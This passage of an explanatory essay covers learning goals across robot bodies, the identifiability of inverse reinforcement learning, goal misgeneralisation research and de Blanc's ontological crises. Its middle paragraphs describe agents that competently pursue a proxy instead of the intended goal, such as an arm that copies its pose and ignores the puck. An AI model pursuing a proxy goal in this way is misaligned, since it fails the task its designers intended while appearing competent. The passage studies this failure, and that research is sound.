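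The same scene can also reveal more about the goal with one body than with another. Suppose a cup and a book are on the table, and a demonstrator who wants the cup on the shelf always takes the cup. A person who would accept any object, and finds both equally easy to lift, takes the cup half the time. Each time a person takes the cup, the odds that the goal is to move the cup rather than any object double, so four independent choices of the cup multiply them by 16. Suppose a gripper finds the book much easier to lift and would take the cup only 5% of the time if any object would do. One choice of the cup by this gripper multiplies the odds by 20, because it would rarely take the cup unless the goal required it.

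The designer can therefore learn more from a few well-chosen situations than from many similar ones. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that an observer who can watch an agent in any environment can identify a reward over d states to within an error of ε, using a number of environments that grows only with log(d/ε). Robotics laboratories don't have that much freedom, but they can choose which objects to put on the table and which bodies to film.

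### Does the goal survive a change of representation?

Training a reward on hands and using it on a gripper also tests, on a small scale, whether an agent's goal stays the same when its way of representing the world changes. Cross-embodiment learning is convenient for studying this because the designer knows the true goal and can control the change. In a simulator, the designer can replace the body, the camera or the state variables one at a time, then check whether the robot still puts the cup on the shelf.

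Research on goal misgeneralisation studies a closely related failure. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues distinguish an agent that loses its skills in a new environment from one that keeps them but pursues the wrong goal. Their experiments used game-like environments designed to encourage broad generalisation, yet agents still failed when the environments changed slightly. More varied training sometimes helped agents distinguish the intended goal from a proxy. According to *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024), such failures occur when training is not diverse enough or when a proxy correlates with the goal during training but not afterwards.

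In experiments by Alakuijala and colleagues, an arm copied its pose in the goal image and ignored the puck. Its behaviour looks much like goal misgeneralisation, because it competently pursued the wrong goal. But goal misgeneralisation occurs when the training reward is right and the policy learns a proxy for it, whereas this policy successfully maximised a learned reward that was itself the proxy. Training the same arm on the true reward distinguishes the two cases, because an arm that then moves the puck was able to do the task all along.

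De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers a more radical change, in which an agent replaces its model of the world, or ontology. If the agent's goal refers to things in the old model, the goal may no longer be well defined, and the agent can't plan towards it until the problem is resolved. The second candidate goal, "an open hand beside the shelf", shows a mild form of this problem, because it has no obvious meaning for a robot that lifts cups by suction. The maps in *Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning* and the method of Fickinger and colleagues are ways to transfer a goal between such different bodies, but the tray and shelf example shows that a map can preserve every distance and still reverse the goal.

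The analogy has limits. Replacing a hand with a gripper changes the body and the images, but the images still show cups and shelves. The learned reward is usually fixed before the new robot trains, so the experiment doesn't test an agent that revises its own model while acting on its goals. The tests also depend on goals simple enough for a programmer to check.

The largest difference from de Blanc's situation is that the designer decides in advance which changes should not matter. Someone who trains a reward on hands and grippers has decided that the position of the cup matters and the difference between skin and metal does not. The training data, the correspondence and the test all reflect that decision. An agent in de Blanc's situation isn't told which changes matter. It may discover that what it called a cup covers several kinds of thing, and it must work out which of them its goal was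 about. When a reward passes every test with new bodies, the designer has already answered that question.
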